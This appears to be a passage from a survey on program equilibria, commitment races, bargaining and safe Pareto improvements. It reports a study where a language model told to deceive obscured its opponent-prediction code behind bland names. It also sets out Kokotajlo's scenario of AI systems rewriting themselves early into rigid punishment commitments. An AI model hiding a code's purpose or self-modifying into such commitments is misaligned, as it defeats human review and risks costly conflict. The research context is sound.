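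The identity holds only at the midpoint. The players need a coupling of 1/4 when both nearly always defect, but 2/3 when both nearly always cooperate. This also explains the earlier result about similarity, where lowering a threshold has a coupling of 1/2, which is too weak to sustain full cooperation with the usual payoffs.

Even a coupling that makes cooperation attractive to a gradual learner may not make it an equilibrium. Todorov and colleagues let θ range from −5 to 5 and checked whether both players choosing 5 was an equilibrium. It was with a coupling of 1.5, but not with 0.7. With a coupling of 0.7, if Bob stays at 5 and Ann drops to −5, she cooperates about 18% of the time while he still cooperates about 82%, and her payoff rises from 3 to about 3.9. A tiny step down from 5 would lower her payoff, so a learner who considered only tiny steps wouldn't discover the gain.

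### Learners that start without coupling

Todorov and colleagues also let the players learn the coupling itself, with a small neural network helping to determine how each player responded to the other. Players who started with a coupling of 1.5 reached high joint payoffs. Players who started with no coupling didn't reliably find cooperation, although the same networks were capable of it. The test was small, with five random starts per condition.

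Oesterheld and colleagues got a similar result with neural networks that received only a measure of how much they differed from their opponent. When two randomly initialised networks took turns learning, each adapting to the other's current behaviour, they usually ended in mutual defection. The researchers then pretrained networks to cooperate with copies of themselves and to make the best reply to randomly generated opponents. These networks found partly cooperative equilibria when they learned against each other.

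A likely explanation is that becoming responsive is a disadvantage at first. If Ann's program starts to reward Bob for cooperating, she gives up some of the gain from defecting. She benefits only once Bob has changed his program in response, and a learner that treats Bob's program as fixed ignores that benefit. Cooperation did spread from random starts in the simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, but those populations already contained DupocBot, so nobody had to invent it.

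### Language models as programmers

People have also struggled to use an opponent's code. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, recalls a 2013 tournament in which each program received its opponent's code. The top three finishers ignored it and played at random.

Language models may be better at this. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave several models 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The most accurate model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and hid the strategies' names, and 84% when they scrambled nearly every name in the code. The models did worse on programs that randomise.

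The researchers then had the model Kimi-K2 write programs for both players. Each match had ten stages. At each stage, each player saw the other's previous program and wrote a new one, and the two new programs played ten rounds in which each could read the other's current code. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, with the usual payoffs, and the Coin Game, where players collect coins on a grid and can harm each other by taking coins of the other's colour. The researchers instructed some players simply to maximise their payoff, others to do so as cooperatively as possible, and others to use deception where it helped. They ran each pairing ten times.

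All three types generally did best against cooperative players. The other two types exploited the cooperative players, but only moderately according to Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, and the deceptive players didn't do much better than their opponents. The researchers also used the average payoffs to model a population in which successful types spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, wholly cooperative and wholly deceptive populations were both stable. In the Coin Game, the simple payoff maximisers took over.

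The programs relied on reading each other's code mostly in the first stage. Later programs for the prisoner's dilemma were simpler, and many were variants of tit for tat. Since the programs played ten rounds at each stage, they could cooperate through ordinary reciprocity. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether language models would find a program equilibrium in a single round.

It does show that readable code can still mislead. One deceptive player in the Coin Game planned to predict its opponent's next move and hide this behind a decoy function that looked like a simple rule. The program it wrote left out the decoy but gave the prediction step bland names that didn't reveal its purpose.

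Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also tested similarity-based cooperation by having another model, DeepSeek-V3, write pairs of programs independently, with instructions to look for similarities in the opponent's code. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves. When both had cooperated in the previous round, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. But the instructions also suggested cooperating at first and using tit for tat if the code was hard to judge, and there was no comparison group that couldn't see the code, so it is unclear how much of the cooperation came from similarity. The models may also have learned these strategies from their training data. Every game had only two players.

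Glass used strategies written in ordinary English instead of programs. In his game, one player can split a sum equally with the other or take it all. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both players' strategies and decides what the first player's strategy requires. Each of nine strategies played all the others and a copy of itself, in both roles. Mirror, which shares if and only if the other would share with it, scored highest. It shared with every strategy, including its own copy, except the one that always takes.

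Mirror's rule doesn't determine the result when Mirror meets its own copy, as with two programs that copy each other. The language model's output was for two Mirrors to share. This took neither identical texts nor a proof, but the rule doesn't require this answer, and a language model can also misinterpret a strategy. Sharing also risked little under these payoffs, since receiving a share once made up for giving one about five times. Because the nine strategies were fixed, the tournament doesn't show whether someone could have written a tenth that exploited them.

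The conditional strategies also differ in which players they share with. Cooperation Coalition takes from players who share with everyone, on the grounds that such players support exploiters. Chivalry takes from anyone who would take from a player who shares with everyone. Both strategies share with their own copies and with Mirror, but they take from each other.

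## Bargaining: which agreement, and who commits first

Suppose Ann and Bob have 10 units to divide, and neither gets anything unless they agree. Even if they can make conditional commitments and trust them completely, the commitment folk theorem allows almost any split. If Bob commits to accepting only a split of 7 for him and 3 for Ann, she does best to commit to taking the 3. The same is true if he commits to a split of 5 and 5, or of 1 and 9.

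The theorem doesn't determine which split Ann and Bob should sign. Ann might submit a device that accepts only a split giving her 6 and punishes any other proposal, while Bob submits one that accepts only a split giving him 6. Each device is part of a different equilibrium, so their disagreement triggers the punishments meant for cheats, and both players get 0. Similarly, two players of fight-or-relinquish who propose different lotteries to the devices of Kalai and colleagues both end up fighting.

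*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows how sensible players can end up in this position. Ann and Bob each have an AI assistant that picks a meeting time, and they meet only if both assistants pick the same one.

| | Bob: slot 1 | Bob: slot 2 | Bob: slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann: slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
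| **Ann: slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose Ann thinks that, with probability *w*, Bob will submit a program that accepts slot 1 if hers is exactly "always slot 1" and picks slot 2 otherwise. If he doesn't, she expects him to submit "always slot 2". Her expected payoff from "always slot 1" is 3*w*, and no other program can get her more than 1, so she should insist on slot 1 if *w* is above one third. If Bob has similar beliefs about her, he insists on slot 2, and they don't meet. Being able to read each other's programs doesn't help, because neither program contains an instruction to give way.

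### When both try to commit

Schelling's house buyer gained by committing while the seller was still free to adjust. In 1982, the economist Vincent Crawford modelled what happens when both sides try to commit at once. Each player announces a demand. If the demands are incompatible, each player privately learns how much they would lose by backing down, then decides whether to do so without knowing what the other will do. If both losses would be large, both players stick to their demands and the talks fail.

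Schelling's union leaders faced a cost of this kind. So does the president in *Bargaining with Revoking Costs*, who would find it harder to win re-election if she failed to get what she had publicly demanded.

A simplified version shows why both players might try to commit. Suppose Ann and Bob will split the 10 units equally unless somebody commits. Each can try to commit to taking 8, and each attempt succeeds independently with probability *q*. If only one succeeds, that player gets 8 and the other gets 2. If both succeed, they get nothing.

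If Bob doesn't try, Ann expects 5 + 3*q* by trying and 5 by not trying. If Bob does try, she expects 5 − 5*q*² by trying and 5 − 3*q* by not trying. So if *q* is below 0.6, Ann does better by trying whatever Bob does. When *q* is one half, this is a prisoner's dilemma, because both try, the talks fail a quarter of the time, and each expects 3.75 instead of the 5 they would get if neither tried.

More reliable commitments turn the game into Chicken. If *q* is 0.8 and Bob tries, Ann expects 1.8 if she also tries and 2.6 if she holds back. Each player now wants to be the only one who tries, so they need some way to decide who that will be.

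Some models do predict a single split. In Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, players can commit because conceding is costly, and their ability to commit depends on their demands. As the cost of conceding becomes very high, the model predicts only the Kalai bargaining solution, which keeps the players' gains in a fixed proportion, such as one to one. Bargainers who are familiar with each other agree immediately, but other equilibria involve delay.

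With more than two players, the voting rule affects whether bargaining is efficient. In *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, players can declare that they will reject any proposal that gives them less than some threshold, and each declaration binds with a known probability. There is always an inefficient equilibrium when a deal needs everyone's consent, but every equilibrium is efficient when it needs only a majority. This is probably because a majority can leave out anyone who demands too much.

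Real people may be less ruthless than these models assume. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlass and Miettinen, 2025) reports an experiment in which the person receiving an offer could commit beforehand to rejecting low ones. The subjects took advantage of this power, but less than the theory predicts.

### The commitment race

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that agents who care only about consequences will want to commit as early as possible. He calls such agents both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who they think will give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats themselves, because they consider only what will happen next and not how the threat came about. Concern for reputation usually restrains them. For example, they won't give in to a bully if doing so would invite more bullying. But when the stakes are high enough,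 or reputation matters little enough, whoever commits first can largely control what the other does.

A commitment comes first, in the sense used here, if the other agent knows about it before choosing its own demand. Each agent learns about the other at its own pace, makes choices along the way, and gives in only to commitments it already knows about. Suppose Ann commits to a demand on Monday and Bob commits to one on Tuesday, before he has learned of hers. Her head start gains her nothing, and they may both be stuck. But if Ann predicts on Monday what Bob will commit to on Tuesday, and lowers her demand to fit, then his commitment comes first, although he makes it later.

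This brings back the regress. Ann wants Bob to respond to her commitment, and Bob wants her to respond to his. She might commit to ignoring any demand he makes to influence her. He might then commit to ignoring commitments of that kind, and so on. Being able to read each other's minds or code doesn't settle which of them should respond to the other's commitment.

*My take on higher-order game theory* sorts these possibilities into orders. In Chicken, a zeroth-order driver gives way to be safe. A first-order driver predicts the other's action and makes the best reply. A second-order driver knows that the other will reply this way, so drives on. Beyond the second order, the game becomes a commitment race.

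Players in the prisoner's dilemma can also race to commit first. A third-order player can commit to cooperating with a probability equal to 51% of the other's probability of cooperating. With the usual payoffs, a second-order opponent then does best to cooperate for certain. The opponent averages 1.53, more than the 1 from mutual defection, and the third-order player averages 3.98. But if both players commit to this rule, each one's probability of cooperating must be 51% of the other's. This is possible only if both probabilities are zero, so both players defect.

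### Committing before you know enough

An early commitment can influence everyone who learns of it before making their own. But an agent that commits early knows less about the world, the other agents and which commitments are wise. All the agents would benefit if everyone learned more before committing, yet each gains by committing sooner. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which players do better together the longer they wait, but each has a reason to stop before the other does. Adopting an updateless policy makes many commitments at once, so agents face the same pressure to adopt one early.

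He imagines two AI systems that think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to resist and punish bullies. One regards any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its standard. When they meet years later, they are locked into war.

The two standards can conflict. Suppose Ann and Bob are dividing 10 units, and Ann can use all 10 but Bob can use only 5. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives them 5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each player the same fraction of the most they could have got, so Ann gets 6⅔ of a possible 10 and Bob gets 3⅓ of a possible 5. If Ann won't accept less than 6⅔ and Bob won't accept less than 5, they can't agree, even though both are only trying to enforce fairness.

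One objection is that intelligent agents would see this coming and make better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early applies before they have had time to become wise. Another objection is that brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. He answers that a machine could bind itself by changing its code, that its threats could be more credible and harder to punish, and that reputation might restrain it less. People also do fight, especially where no authority governs them. A third objection is that any system foolish enough to fall for the argument for committing early would also fall for other arguments to act before it is too late, and so would be too incompetent to do harm. He hopes this is true but wouldn't rely on it.

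Kokotajlo isn't certain that the problem is serious. The argument is weakest where it assumes that the other side will give in, because committing early helps only if they do. If Bob would reject any split that gave him less than 5, no matter when Ann made her demand, she would gain nothing by committing early. However, Bob's rule is also a commitment, and it helps only if Ann's idea of a fair share is compatible with his.

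### Talking before signing

The simplest remedy is to talk first. If two players want to match and don't mind how, one of them only has to name an option. Talk is less useful when their interests conflict, because either player can claim that they won't accept less than 6.

The economist Matthew Rabin showed, as DiGiovanni and colleagues describe, that players in bargaining problems who talk first get at least the lowest payoff that a Pareto efficient outcome would give them, provided that they know each other's strategies exactly. In the meeting game, slots 1 and 2 are Pareto efficient, so this minimum is 1 for each player. The guarantee fails if players can be wrong about each other. Vasco Santos found much the same when players take turns to speak.

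The players therefore need a shared language, and the guarantee also requires correct expectations, which the regress made hard to obtain. Even then, a player may be guaranteed nothing. When Ann and Bob divide 10 units, giving Bob everything is efficient, so Ann's worst efficient payoff is 0. Talk may reveal that they disagree about fairness, but it gives neither a reason to adopt the other's standard.

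### Taking turns to commit

A fixed procedure could decide who commits when. In the preliminary draft *Commitment Design*, Xiong (2018) considers a planner who doesn't know which game the players face but can set the rules for their commitments. The order matters because when Ann and Bob disagree about which concert to attend, whoever commits first gets their choice.

Xiong reports earlier results by Itai Arieli, Yakov Babichenko and Moshe Tennenholtz on a class of procedures they call DFS mechanisms. With two players, a procedure in this class can always produce an efficient outcome, provided that no player is indifferent between two outcomes unless everyone is. With four or more players, no procedure in the class can always do so. The three-player case remained open.

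Xiong avoids the impossibility result by using a different procedure, modelled on international negotiations such as the 18 rounds of talks before China joined the World Trade Organization:

1. The players take turns to announce the strategies they would commit to.
2. They then take turns to accept or reject the whole package.
3. If everyone accepts, the package becomes binding. If anyone rejects it, a new round begins.
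4. If the last round fails, they play the game without commitments.

In a prisoner's dilemma where Ann moves first and Bob sees her move, both defect and get 1 if they can't make commitments. With one round of negotiation, Ann can announce that she will cooperate. If Bob announces that he will defect, she rejects the deal and he gets 1. If he announces that he will cooperate in return, both accept and get 3.

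The general proof uses the same idea. Anyone can reject the first package and get what they would have got with one round fewer, so an extra round never leaves anyone worse off. Xiong shows that an extra round makes everyone strictly better off if the outcome would otherwise have been inefficient. Since there are only finitely many outcomes, enough rounds always lead to an efficient one. If players can be indifferent in other ways, some equilibrium is efficient, but others may not be.

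The procedure prevents waste but doesn't divide the gains fairly. If Ann chooses a concert first and Bob follows her, they hear Bach, which is already efficient. Further rounds won't change this, because Ann would reject anything worse for her.

For games in which players can't see each other's moves, Xiong adds a severe penalty for everyone if the last round fails. Players will then accept any package to avoid the penalty. Suppose Ann and Bob are about to make simultaneous demands in whole units, and neither gets anything if the total exceeds 10. If Ann announces first, she can commit to 9, and Bob's best response is to commit to 1.

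*Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) shows that who commits first can also affect whether the outcome is efficient. It studies games in which a sender has information, a receiver acts on it, and both can promise payments. If the receiver commits first, its offer can shape what the sender then wants to commit to, and every finite game of this kind has an efficient equilibrium.

Such a procedure works only if the players accept the same order of speaking and the same enforcer, and know each other's preferences. Disagreement about fairness doesn't matter in the theory, which assumes that everyone accepts any improvement, however lopsided. It would matter if Bob had already bound himself to reject anything below 5, and the race to commit first would then take place before the first round.

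### Refusing unfair offers some of the time

Ann can discourage unfair offers without rejecting them all. Suppose she thinks that 5 is fair and Bob offers her 4, keeping 6. If she accepts with probability *r*, he expects 6*r*. He could have had 5 by making a fair offer, so he gains nothing if *r* is just under 5/6. In general, if he offers *x*, which is less than 5, she should accept with a probability just under 5/(10 − *x*).

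| Bob's offer | Ann accepts with probability just under | Ann's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **4** | 5/6, or 83% | 3.3 |
| **3** | 5/7, or 71% | 2.1 |
| **2** | 5/8, or 63% | 1.3 |
| **1** | 5/9, or 56% | 0.6 |

Bob expects slightly less than 5 in every row, so he does best to offer 5. Ann therefore doesn't have to commit before he does. Committing to a low offer doesn't help Bob, even if Ann learns of it before she replies, as long as he can predict her rule.

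This rule also wastes less than outright refusal when the two disagree about what is fair. If Bob believes he deserves 6 and offers 4, they still agree about five times out of six. In the earlier case, where Ann's standard gives her 6⅔ and Bob's gives him 5, he offers 5 and keeps 5. She thinks he should keep only 3⅓, so she accepts with a probability just under two thirds. On average that wastes about a third of the value, while two rigid commitments would waste all of it.

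Ann could try to abuse the rule by pretending that 6 is her fair share. If Bob gives in, he keeps 4. If he still offers 5, she accepts just under 80% of the time, so each of them expects just under 4. Bob therefore loses almost nothing by holding firm. Ann would have had 5 by being honest, so pretending helps her only if he tends to give in.

The rule can work even if the players have different standards of fairness, but the further apart the standards are, the more often the players end up with nothing. Both players have to know how much there is to divide and what each share is worth to the other. Ann also has to be able to carry out her refusals. Once Bob has offered 4, she would rather take it than get nothing, so she needs a commitment device or a reputation that makes her rule credible.

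### Making conflict less costly

Another approach leaves the dispute unresolved but reduces the damage it does. Suppose two countries would otherwise go to war over some territory. They could instead hold a lottery that gives each country the same chance of getting the territory as it would have of winning the war, so that nobody has to fight.

This is an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change that leaves every player at least as well off as they would have been without it, whatever that outcome would have been. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) developed the idea for players who hand their decisions to representatives. In its main example, Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert that contains oil. Each appoints a commission, which decides whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. Raising an army is always the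 better choice, because a country with an army can invade one without. If both countries send armies to demand the desert, they go to war.

The two parliaments don't know what their commissions will decide, but they can tell the commissions not to raise armies and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as a war.

| | With armies | Without armies, as the commissions value it | Without armies, as the countries value it |
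|---|---|---|---|
| **Both demand** | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| **Only Aliceland demands** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Only Bobbesia demands** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Neither demands** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same problem as before under different names, so Oesterheld and Conitzer assume they will make the same choices. Whenever there would have been a war, both countries now get 1 instead of −3, and nothing else changes. The parliaments don't need to estimate how likely war was. If each commission would have demanded the desert a quarter of the time, for example, each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1.

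The commissions must keep treating the clash as a disaster. If they used the countries' real payoffs, both would always demand the desert, and each country would get 1. A country that would otherwise have got 2 would be worse off, so the change wouldn't be safe. Each parliament's instructions must also apply only if the other parliament gives matching ones, because otherwise one country could send an army against an unarmed opponent.

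Sometimes one player can make the change alone. In another example from Oesterheld and Conitzer, two robots share a resource. One has an incentive to steal it, so the other wastes effort guarding it. The first robot's owner can forbid it to steal, but have it choose between projects as if it were still stealing and the resource were still guarded. The other robot can then stop guarding, and both owners benefit.

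These improvements require the players to agree on how to fight over the desert, but not on who should have it. They can't remove every inefficiency, though. Suppose one player will get 4 and the other 0, with each equally likely to get the 4, so that each gets 2 on average. They could instead agree on 3 each. That agreement is better for both on average, but it isn't safe, because the player who would have got 4 loses 1.

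There may also be several safe improvements to choose from. If one version of the unarmed clash gave Aliceland the desert peacefully, the two countries would disagree about which version to adopt. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a player can be "dove-ish" and accept whichever safe improvement the other demands, as long as no further safe improvement is possible. The dove still does at least as well as it would without a deal. If both players are doves, they need another rule for choosing.

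Later work assumes less about what the players can enforce. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) considers promises that others can check by watching the game, so nobody has to inspect a representative's instructions. In one version, the players promise to let the result of a harmless "token" game determine what they do in the real one, then announce their moves in the token game. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) addresses the related problem of choosing a game for others to play without knowing which equilibrium they will reach.

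### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues apply safe Pareto improvements to players who have beliefs about each other and submit their own programs. Each program contains a default program and a rule for replacing inefficient outcomes with better ones. The programs first compute the outcome their defaults would produce. If it is inefficient and both rules replace it with the same better outcome, the programs carry out that replacement. Otherwise, they follow their defaults.

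In the meeting game, Ann's default might be to insist on slot 1 and Bob's to insist on slot 2. If each adds a rule that replaces a missed meeting with slot 3, they meet and get 1 each. Ann loses nothing by adding the rule, as long as Bob's program wouldn't treat her worse for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that players are certain of this, on the grounds that nobody has a reason to punish a rule that does them no harm.

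But the two rules might name different improvements, which would bring back the original problem. To solve this, each program announces a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, a selection rule picks an outcome that both accept. Ann could accept slot 1, slot 3 and lotteries between them. She would then get slot 1 if Bob turned out generous and slot 3 if he offered nothing better.

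The sets have to depend on the other program because Ann might do worse if she added slot 3 unconditionally. If Bob would have accepted something better for her, the selection rule might pick slot 3 instead. With a conditional set, she can limit slot 3 to cases where she would otherwise do worse.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players then have no reason to refuse an extension of their sets that guarantees everyone at least their worst efficient payoff. Rabin's result guarantees the same level, but here the players don't need to know each other's strategies. Their programs must be able to read each other, recognise the renegotiation format and use the same selection rule, and the players must believe that nobody will punish the extension. Agreeing on the selection rule isn't another bargaining problem, because players can build any advantage they want into their sets instead.

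Disagreement about fairness can still prevent them from getting more than this minimum. In the meeting game, each is sure of getting 1, but they may never agree on slot 1, slot 2 or a lottery between the two, which would give them a total of 4. When they divide 10 units, the minimum the theorem guarantees is 0.

The comparison also assumes that players keep their default programs, but they might change them. Without renegotiation, Bob risks missing the meeting if he insists on slot 2. If he is sure that a clash will lead to slot 3, his worst payoff from insisting is 1, the same as he would get by giving in, so he has every reason to insist. So does Ann. They will then always meet at slot 3, even if one of them would otherwise have given way and let the other have a payoff of 3. Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid this by making the representatives fear a clash as much as before. Players who write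 their own programs know that the clash is harmless, so they would need some other reason to hold back.
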